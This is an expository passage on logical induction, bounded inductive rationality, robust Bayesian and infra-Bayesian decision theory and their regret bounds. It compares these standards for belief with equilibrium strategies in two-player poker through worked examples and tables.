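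Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. On day 10 it owns ten shares worth a dollar each in every plausible world, so it is $5 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the market because its profit grows without limit while it is never down more than $4.50.

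A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence separately. A trader who buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents spends 5 dollars. Once the deductive process outputs "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

### Weaker than the Dutch book test, and stricter

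The criterion relaxes the classical test in two ways. First, it considers only efficient traders, which can't win simply by doing a computation that is out of the reasoner's reach. Second, a limited profit doesn't count as exploitation, so a reasoner can lose a million dollars to a trader and still be a logical inductor, as long as the trader's possible gains never exceed some fixed amount.

The criterion is stricter in another respect. A Dutch book has to make money in every case, while a trader exploits the market even if its gains are unbounded only in worlds that nobody has ruled out. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms can't refute falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in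 which they all pay out. So a logical inductor's price for such a sentence can't fall to zero in the limit, although the laws of probability alone would allow it.

### Building the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates all the efficient traders and chooses prices that their combined strategy can't exploit. It has four steps.

1. List the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program is efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid trading rule when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
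2. Cap the losses. For each trader, the algorithm makes copies with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. If a trader would never have lost that much anyway, the copy trades exactly as the original does.
3. Combine the copies. The copy of trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$ and starts trading on day $k$. The weighted sum of all the copies is a single trader, which the paper calls the trading firm.
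4. Find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever world is the true one.

The weights keep the firm's total losses below $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$ dollars. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The firm would own a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars on the other copies, so it would also exploit the market. Therefore, if the firm cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

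For one event and one bettor, defensive forecasting needs only a price at which a continuous stake crosses zero. The firm trades many sentences at once, and its demand for one of them can depend on the price of another. The proof therefore uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The map here raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell:

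$$P(\phi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ P(\phi) + s(\phi))\big),$$

where $s(\phi)$ is the number of shares the firm would buy at the prices $P$. At a fixed point, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at a full dollar, or sells it for nothing. It can't make money on any of these.

Applying the map repeatedly won't necessarily find a fixed point. Suppose a trader compares $\phi$ with "not not $\phi$", buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the difference in price. If the prices start at 0.3 and 0.5, the map swaps them every time it is applied, even though any two equal prices are a fixed point. The algorithm instead searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. Over all days, the firm's gains add up to less than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and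 neither does any efficient trader.

If trades didn't have to vary continuously with prices, there might be no suitable prices, just as a defensive forecaster has no single safe forecast against a stake that jumps. Formal arithmetic can express a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices of a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether a given price will be below 50 cents.

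### Why the prices settle down

Many proofs about logical inductors show that if the desired property failed, some efficient trader could exploit the market. The proof that the price of every sentence converges is one example.

Suppose the price of $\phi$ never settles. Then it must swing across some gap infinitely often, say from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is low and sell it when the price is next high, without having to predict when the swings will happen.

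This trader needs two corrections. It can't switch abruptly from buying to not buying, so it buys a full share at 40 cents or less, nothing at 45 or more, and a fraction in between. It sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents. It also limits its holdings to one share. If it bought 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it might profit every time, but its possible losses would be unbounded.

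The corrected trader pays less than 45 cents for each share and sells it for more than 55, so it earns at least 10 cents per round trip. It is never down more than 45 cents. If the price kept swinging forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit and it would exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge. The argument works wherever the gap is, because there is an efficient trader for every possible gap.

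### What a logical inductor learns

Similar traders force the limiting prices to obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. A simpler program could also get the theorems right in the limit by pricing every sentence at 0 and changing the price to 1 when it finds a proof. Logical inductors are more interesting because they can give theorems high prices before proofs are found.

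Suppose a fast program writes out a list of sentences that are all theorems, though their proofs get longer and longer. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ must approach 1, even if its proof won't appear for another $10^n$ days. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share at a discount, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. The waits might be enormous, but the definition of exploitation includes no penalty for delay.

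For example, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this as a general rule. By day $n$, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that the $n$th output will be one of the three. Its prices for 0, 1 and 2 also approach a total of one dollar, even if it can't predict which one will be printed. If no efficient method can pick out distant digits of π among which 7 is unusually common or rare, its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

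Calibration is harder to guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular digit of π is even and all false if it is odd, and that digit is too far out to compute in time. The sensible price is 50 cents throughout. But each cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging, from about 90% or more after a true cluster to about 10% or less after a false one. The prices would therefore look badly calibrated to anyone who checked the record at the end of a cluster.

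Suppose a logical inductor prices a series of sentences at about 80 cents each. If the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes back close to 80% infinitely often. A stronger result covers sequences with good feedback, where an efficient program can determine each answer before the inductor has to price the next sentence. The average error then goes to zero. A defensive forecaster always has this kind of feedback.

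### No useful bound on speed

These results all concern the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount in one day. The same is true of the first million days, so a logical inductor could have absurd beliefs for the entire time anyone uses it.

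Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is no computable formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other checks every margin for a day, after the computed one, when the price is outside that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic.

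The construction limits what each trader can win, but the limit can be very large. The firm's possible gains stay below 1 dollar and the other copies lose at most 2 dollars in total, so the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader number 3 with a budget of 4 dollars, that is 384 dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of 1 dollar, it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the trader that exploits a simple pattern comes late in the list, the pattern could go uncorrected for a very long time.

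The running time is just as bad, since each day's prices come from a brute-force search over every relevant assignment of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that can't be computed but has influenced practical ones. They suggest trying a small set of fast traders with approximate prices, but didn't test this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task or set an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

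### Every logical inductor as a market

The algorithm gets unexploitable prices by simulating a market. Other algorithms might get them differently, but any logical inductor's prices could have come from a market that includes all the efficient traders.

To see this, take the prices as given and cap the traders' losses as before. Each capped trader's possible gains are bounded. If the original trader ever loses its whole budget, its capped copy stops trading, and if it never does, the copy's gains are bounded because it doesn't exploit the prices. We can then give each capped trader a weight small enough that the weighted gains add up to a finite amount. Add one more trader who always takes the other side of everyone else's combined trades, so that supply matches demand at the given prices. If the prices were exploitable, this trader would run out of money, but here its losses can't exceed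 the others' weighted gains, so a finite budget is enough.

This describes the prices but not the reasoning behind them. The extra trader can be almost anything, and it may be almost entirely responsible for the prices.

### The limiting prices fail the test

A reasoner who started with a logical inductor's limiting prices and never changed them would be exploitable, even though it is natural to think of those prices as the inductor's perfected beliefs.

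We can add to the language an endless series of yes-or-no facts that the axioms don't mention. There are $2^m$ ways to fill in the first $m$ facts, and exactly one of them is right. The limiting prices of these descriptions add up to one, so at least one description costs no more than $2^{-m}$ dollars. If a market used these limiting prices every day, a trader could go through all the descriptions, spending a dollar on one each day and selling it back the next. It would always recover its dollar, so it would never risk more than that. But when it reached the cheap description of 20 facts, its dollar would buy more than a million shares, and the axioms can't rule out that they will pay. Longer descriptions would make the possible gains unbounded. Against a real logical inductor, the price may fall before the trader can sell.

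This suggests that the criterion is slightly too strict. The trader makes its enormous gains only in worlds to which the prices assign a tiny probability, and it seems harsh to call a reasoner irrational for that. One possible repair is to count unbounded gains only if they occur across a set of worlds with positive probability. Either way, the criterion constrains how beliefs change over time and can't define ideal final beliefs.

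### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions, and using its prices to choose is awkward. An agent comparing two actions has to ask what would happen if it took each of them. If the agent is a fixed program that will take the first, the axioms refute the sentence "the agent takes the second", and its price goes to zero. "Logical Induction" by Garrabrant and colleagues gives no guarantee that prices conditional on such a sentence are reasonable.

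*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by judging choices directly. In each of a sequence of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward for that option only. Hypotheses take the place of traders. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward, which together are in effect a bid for control of the decision. The agent has to meet two conditions.

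- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for turning it down. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in some set of test rounds $M$, and the record $\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t)$ must fall without limit, where $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ the promise.

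Neither condition constrains an agent much by itself. An agent that always estimates 1 would outbid every hypothesis, but it would overestimate. If it always estimated 0 instead, it would avoid overestimating, but almost every hypothesis would outbid it and need testing.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment $x_t$ or the value of some distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record can't fall, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis delivers more than it promises on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least about 1/2 too. The agent must also earn what it estimates, which it can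 do only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the sure payment when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions also handle a choice that defeats a logically omniscient agent. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always want to make the other one. Under these conditions, the hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent must learn to earn 1/2, which it can only do by choosing that option. A hypothesis that promises more than 1/2 for the second option fails every test, because that option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

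Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches that level. An agent that can refuse bets therefore can't keep losing money to a bookie. Like logical induction, the theory doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it covers only the reward from the current decision, not the effect on later ones. When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of joint play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that includes mutual cooperation, but the theorem doesn't specify which pattern will emerge.

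## Robust Bayesian belief as a game against nature

A logical inductor guards against traders who look for patterns that its prices have missed. Robust Bayesian statistics instead deals with a reasoner who must make a forecast while knowing only a few facts about a probability distribution. The robust choice is the forecast with the smallest expected loss in the worst case that those facts allow. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) analyses this choice as a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent called Nature.

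### A forecast that costs the same whatever Nature does

The reasoner knows that the true distribution belongs to some set $\Gamma$. Nature picks a distribution $P$ from the set, the reasoner picks a forecast $q$ without seeing $P$, and chance then draws an outcome $x$ from $P$. The reasoner incurs the logarithmic loss, $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits. The loss is 1 bit if the forecast gave the outcome probability 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and infinite if it gave 0.

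Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the reasoner knows only that the first has probability 1/2. The table gives the expected loss, in bits, of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Truth is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | Truth is (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Truth is (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1/2, 2/5, 1/10) | 1.66 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | infinite | 1 | infinite |

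The even forecast loses 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half, so it averages 1.5 bits however Nature divides the remaining probability. Someone who guesses that the second outcome is likelier than the third might instead forecast (1/2, 2/5, 1/10). This saves about a third of a bit on average if the third outcome never happens, but the average loss rises to about 2.16 bits if the second never happens. If the true probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), a reasoner who knew them would lose only 1 bit on average. The even forecast loses half a bit more than that, much as equilibrium play at poker gives up the profit from exploiting an opponent's habits.

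Nature's best choice is also (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Against any distribution $P$, the best forecast is $P$ itself, and its expected loss is the entropy $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$. Among the distributions that give the first outcome probability 1/2, the one that splits the remaining probability evenly has the highest entropy, 1.5 bits.

The two choices form a saddle point. If $L(P,q)$ is the expected loss, this means that

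$$L(P, q^*) \;\le\; L(P^*, q^*) \;\le\; L(P^*, q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } \Gamma \text{ and every forecast } q .$$

The second inequality makes $q^*$ the best forecast against $P^*$, so $q^*$ equals $P^*$ and the middle term is $H(P^*)$. Any other forecast has at least that much loss against $P^*$, so $q^*$ has the smallest worst-case loss. Grünwald and Dawid call $q^*$ a robust Bayes act. The first inequality implies that $P^*$ has the highest entropy in the set, because $H(P) \le L(P,q^*) \le H(P^*)$ for every other $P$.

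When a saddle point exists, the maximum-entropy distribution is also the minimax forecast. Statisticians had long recommended this distribution but disagreed about why. The game gives anyone who wants to limit their worst-case loss a reason to choose it.

A version of the minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point under fairly broad conditions. The set of possible distributions should be closed, and it should be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Without convexity, there may be no saddle point. Suppose the reasoner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Both possible distributions have zero entropy, but forecasting either one risks an infinite loss, while forecasting 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit. Adding the mixtures to the set restores the saddle point, because the even mixture then has the highest entropy.

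### Different losses, different forecasts

The same reasoning works when the reasoner knows an average. Suppose a quantity can be 0, 1 or 2 and its average is 10/7. The maximum-entropy forecast is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Each step up doubles the probability and therefore cuts the loss by 1 bit, so the expected loss depends only on the average and is 1.38 bits for every distribution with that average.

Grünwald and Dawid extend the theory to other losses by defining each loss's entropy as the smallest expected loss for someone who knows the distribution. Under the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, the probabilities must rise in equal steps instead of doubling. The robust forecast for the same quantity is (5/42, 1/3, 23/42), or about 12%, 33% and 55%, compared with 14%, 29% and 57% under logarithmic loss.

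With some losses, maximizing entropy doesn't help. Suppose the reasoner has to name one of the three outcomes in the first example and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Naming the first outcome loses 1/2 on average, whatever Nature does. But every distribution in the set, including (1/2, 1/2, 0), has entropy 1/2 under this loss. Naming the second outcome is also optimal against (1/2, 1/2, 0), but it always loses if the truth is (1/2, 0, 1/2).

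A reasoner therefore can't choose a safe forecast without knowing how errors will be penalized. This dependence suits decision-making, but it makes the robust forecast a doubtful guide to what someone should believe. Grünwald and Dawid neither defend nor attack the approach, but they warn that maximum entropy's known conflicts with Bayesian updating also arise in their more general version.

### Choosing before or after the evidence

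*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) illustrates the updating problem with an example. An event has probability 2/3. The reasoner sees a signal, 0 or 1, and then predicts whether the event will happen, without knowing how the signal relates to it. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1.

The best plan in advance is to predict the event whatever the signal, which is wrong one time in three. But if the signal is 0 and the reasoner updates every distribution in the set on it, the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1, so the minimax choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The same happens if the signal is 1. The reasoner knows in advance that they will abandon the better plan, so they should be willing to pay not to see the signal.

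The coin toss guards against the event being certain not to happen whichever signal appears. This is impossible because the event's overall probability is 2/3, though the event could be certain not to happen given one of the signals. Grünwald and Halpern attribute the inconsistency to confusing two games. If a bookie picks the distribution before the signal appears, the original plan is right. If the bookie picks it afterwards, the coin toss is right, whether judged before or after the signal.

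They also prove that updating every distribution in the set gives a minimax plan if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one member's signal probabilities with other members' probabilities for the event given each signal. But the smallest rectangular set that contains the set in this example includes all distributions, so using it would discard the only fact the reasoner had.

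Timing also affects how much a cautious reasoner can learn from data. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) considers someone deciding between two equally likely states using signals that are right with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. If Nature maximizes this person's expected loss, it makes the signals worthless and the person ignores them. Che and colleagues therefore minimize regret, measured against an observer who knows how reliable the signals are. After one signal, the best belief in the state it indicates is 3/4, which is 1/4 too high if the signal is worthless and 1/4 too low if it is perfect.

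If Nature could set the reliability after seeing the data, more signals would not reduce the worst-case regret. If the reliability is fixed and above 1/2, the cautious reasoner eventually learns the state, but the error shrinks like $e^{-C\sqrt{n}}$ after $n$ signals, for some constant $C$. In large samples, reaching an error of 0.01% therefore takes about four times as much data as reaching 1%, compared with about twice as much for someone who knows the reliability.

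### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, applies worst-case reasoning to an agent that acts and observes many times in a world it can't fully model. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of precise hypotheses, and the standard guarantees require the true environment to be on the list. Non-realizability, the case where the true environment is missing from the list, is hard to avoid when the environment contains other agents, because two agents usually can't each hold a complete model of the other.

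*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of how badly a Bayesian can then do. Someone who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias watches it land heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. At the end of each long run, they give a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run lands entirely on the other side, so their forecasts never converge.

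An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, and the other bits may follow any rule, even one that no computer could calculate. The agent has a prior over many such sets. If set $\Gamma_i$ has prior weight $w_i$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

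$$\sum_i w_i \, \min_{P \in \Gamma_i} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U] ,$$

where $U$ is the total reward. It averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and imagines an adversary only within each one. A hypothesis that allows anything at all to happen has the same worst case for every policy, so it doesn't influence the choice.

Gelb uses a betting game to show what the sets can achieve. The game has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent called Omega, who can predict both the answers and the player's replies, picks one question to ask. The player may refuse to bet, or bet on an answer to win $1.10 if it is right and lose $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his reply has no effect on which answer is correct. Whatever single distribution he uses, one answer has a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents on average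 by betting. But Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way that Omega might choose the question. At worst, she would lose by betting and get zero by refusing, so she refuses. Gelb calls Bob's losses a Dutch book, although Bob loses only on average and still wins a quarter of the rounds.

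Kosoy and Appel also had to address the inconsistency that Grünwald and Halpern describe. When the agent sees evidence, their update rule records, for each distribution, the expected reward in the branches that the evidence has ruled out. In the example with the signal, suppose a correct prediction has a reward of 1, the signal is 0, and the agent had planned to predict the event after a 1. Predicting the event now gives a total expected reward of 2/3 under every distribution, because the expected rewards from the two branches add up to the event's overall probability. Tossing a coin gives only 1/3 if the event happens exactly when the signal is 0, so the agent keeps to its plan.

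### Regret against the worst case

To show that such agents can learn, researchers prove bounds on their regret. Most of this work concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which each arm has an unknown set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set every round. Let $V^*$ be the highest average reward that an agent who knew these sets could guarantee. The regret over $T$ rounds is

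$$R_T \;=\; T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. This benchmark is easier to meet than the one for poker algorithms, the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose one arm pays off between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%. The second arm guarantees 40%, so an agent that always chooses it has no regret in this sense, even if it gets only 40% while the first arm would have paid 70%.

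*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the unknown sets depend on the arm in a suitably linear way. It proves a similar rate for environments with several states, where the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Part of the method estimates the environment by imitating a prediction market. The paper does not show how to run it in reasonable time.

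*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in polynomial time for one linear case, in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. A simpler version, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, shows how it works. This version plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of candidate average outcomes and picks the arm with the best worst case inside it. The region starts small, so its worst-case estimates are optimistic. If a block's average falls inside the region, the reward was about as good as estimated. If the average falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the region, which happens only a logarithmic number of times.

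No algorithm can do substantially better than $\sqrt{T}$, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that limit. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so those problems probably have no efficient learning algorithm.

### The charge of pessimism

One objection to minimax is that planning for the worst seems likely to waste opportunities. Someone who applied minimax literally would plan for a fatal stroke in the next minute, since nothing rules one out. Grünwald and Halpern think the objection is partly unjustified, because the minimax choice often matches what a Bayesian with a maximum-entropy prior would do. The forecast (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for example, is not very pessimistic.

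Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent treats only what it can't learn as adversarial. One hypothesis in its prior can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and if the evidence supports that hypothesis, the agent will plan using that limit. Appel and Kosoy make this precise. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, some more informative than others, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. In the example with two arms, suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always pays off 70% of the time. If that is true, low regret requires the agent to learn it and get a payoff about 70% of the time.

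The reply depends on having the right hypotheses in the prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, and plans for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

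| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian with a good prior. It did far worse in mostly safe worlds. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

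In another test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

In the experiment with risky worlds, a designer could instead make "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses with prior weights. The agent would then learn as a Bayesian does, and a bad prior could mislead it in the same way. So someone still has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which get worst-case treatment. The losses from learning can also be too large. The agent can find out whether the better arm is dangerous only by pulling it, and one catastrophe cancels the extra reward from 2,500 safe pulls.

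## Where the comparison between poker and belief holds and where it fails

An equilibrium strategy for two-player poker and the three standards for belief share the same basic parts.

| | Two-player poker | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction | Robust Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | probabilities of each action at each information set | a forecast every round | prices for all sentences every day | a single forecast |
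| Opponent | the other player | Skeptic, who bets, and Reality, who picks outcomes | a trader | Nature |
| Payoff | chips | Skeptic's winnings | the trader's net worth | the forecaster's expected loss |
| Guarantee | at least the game value on average | Skeptic's capital never grows | no trader has bounded losses and unbounded gains | the smallest worst-case expected loss |
| Opponent class | every strategy the rules allow | continuous betting strategies, announced in advance | continuous trading strategies that a program can write down in polynomial time | every distribution in a given set |

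Researchers have already drawn some links between games and belief. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain forecasting problem is equivalent to regret minimization, and *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts a proof from the theory of learning in games. Matching poker with all three standards is this report's inference from the two literatures, and the table leaves out several differences.

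### Small losses forever and large losses for a while

A poker program with an exploitability of 1 mbb/g is excellent, but a best-responding opponent still wins a thousand big blinds from it every million hands, and these losses grow without limit as play continues. A logical inductor can lose a dollar a day to some trader for a million days and still meet its standard, as long as the trader's gains eventually level off.

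Suppose one player loses a thousandth of a big blind per hand forever, and another loses one big blind per hand for a million hands and then nothing. Only the second would pass a test that ignores finite losses, but the first has lost less in total until both have played a billion hands. The lifetime of play used to define "essentially solved" for Cepheus is about 61 million hands. Over that many hands, the first player would lose 61,000 big blinds and the second a million.

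Exploitability measures one fixed strategy, while the logical induction criterion applies to an endless process of revising prices. The poker counterpart of that process is a solving algorithm such as counterfactual regret minimization, which also reaches zero exploitability only in the limit. Any strategy it returns after a finite run may be slightly exploitable.

This explains why the two measures look so different, but the solver still has an advantage because a theorem bounds its exploitability after any given number of iterations. Defensive forecasting has similar bounds for any given number of rounds. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound, so the objection applies to logical induction but not to betting tests in general.

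### A fixed strategy or a learner

A logical inductor and an equilibrium strategy are both supposed to be safe against everyone in some class. An equilibrium strategy is safe in every hand, and a player can repeat it forever, but a reasoner who froze a logical inductor's prices, even at their limiting values, would be exploitable. Exploitation is defined over the whole sequence of prices, so no single day's prices are exploitable or unexploitable on their own.

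A learner can have no regret at rock-paper-scissors while playing a pure strategy in every round, even though a best response would beat whichever pure strategy it plays in a round. By definition, logical inductors are therefore similar to no-regret learners in this respect.

The two standards still appear to differ. Suppose a strategy trades at most one share a day, and let $g_t$ be its profit on day $t$, between −1 and 1. Under the natural version of the no-regret property, the average of $g_t$ can't stay above zero in the long run, but the total profit over $T$ days may keep growing, for example like $\sqrt{T}$. Under logical induction, the total profit can't grow without limit if the strategy's losses are bounded.

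Reinvestment connects them. Suppose that each day's questions have answers by the next day, and that a trader starts with one dollar and multiplies the strategy's trades by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its current wealth. After $T$ days it has

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\varepsilon g_t)$$

dollars. This trader can't go into debt, so against a logical inductor its wealth must stay below some limit $C$. Taking logarithms, as in the proof that betting forces calibration, gives

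$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon T} + \varepsilon .$$

As $T$ grows, the right side falls to $\varepsilon$. Such a trader exists for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the original strategy's average profit can't stay above zero. On questions with prompt answers, a logical inductor therefore has no regret against any efficient strategy of this kind.

The converse is false, since a market can pass the no-regret test and still be exploitable. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and correctly on all other days. A trader who buys one share on each of the bad days has made 50 dollars after 10,000 days. That is half a cent per day, and the average keeps falling towards zero, so the market passes the test. But the trader's total profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. Logical induction rules out endlessly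 repeated mistakes even when they become rare.

Logical induction also uses a richer class of opponents than the fixed actions that define external regret. A player with no external regret may never notice that an opponent is rotating through rock, paper and scissors, but a simple trader can bet on the rotation. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast traders, who needn't predict anything, with the experts in standard forecasting methods, who must each make their own prediction. For example, if shares in a sentence and its negation together cost much less than a dollar, a trader can profit by buying both without knowing what the sentence means.

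The inequality above also partly answers the complaint about finite losses. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limits the gains of trader number $k$, starting with one dollar, to $3 \times 2^{k+1}$ dollars. For $k = 100$ the limit is more than $10^{30}$ dollars, but exponential growth reaches it fairly soon. If this trader stakes 2% of its wealth a day and averages a profit of 10 cents per share, its wealth grows by at least 0.16% a day on average. It would hit the limit within about 44,000 days, so it can't keep up that average for longer.

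Each further place on the list adds only about 430 days, but there are about 10⁶⁰ programs of 200 bits, so most traders of even that modest length come far too late on the list for the bound to be useful. The bound also requires prompt answers, since no computable bound exists when a proof may take arbitrarily long to appear.

### Known rules and an unknown world

A poker solver starts with a complete description of the cards, the legal bets and the payoffs. Nobody has a comparable description of the world, so a reasoner may seem to have no game to solve.

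The reasoner's game is the betting game, and its rules are complete. The reasoner doesn't know how the outcomes arise, just as a poker player doesn't know how the opponent chooses actions. Garrabrant and colleagues stress how little their algorithm needs to start with. It receives only messages from the deductive process such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", with no explanation of which sentences the numbers stand for. If the sentences described the bits of a webcam image, the same algorithm would learn to predict the video.

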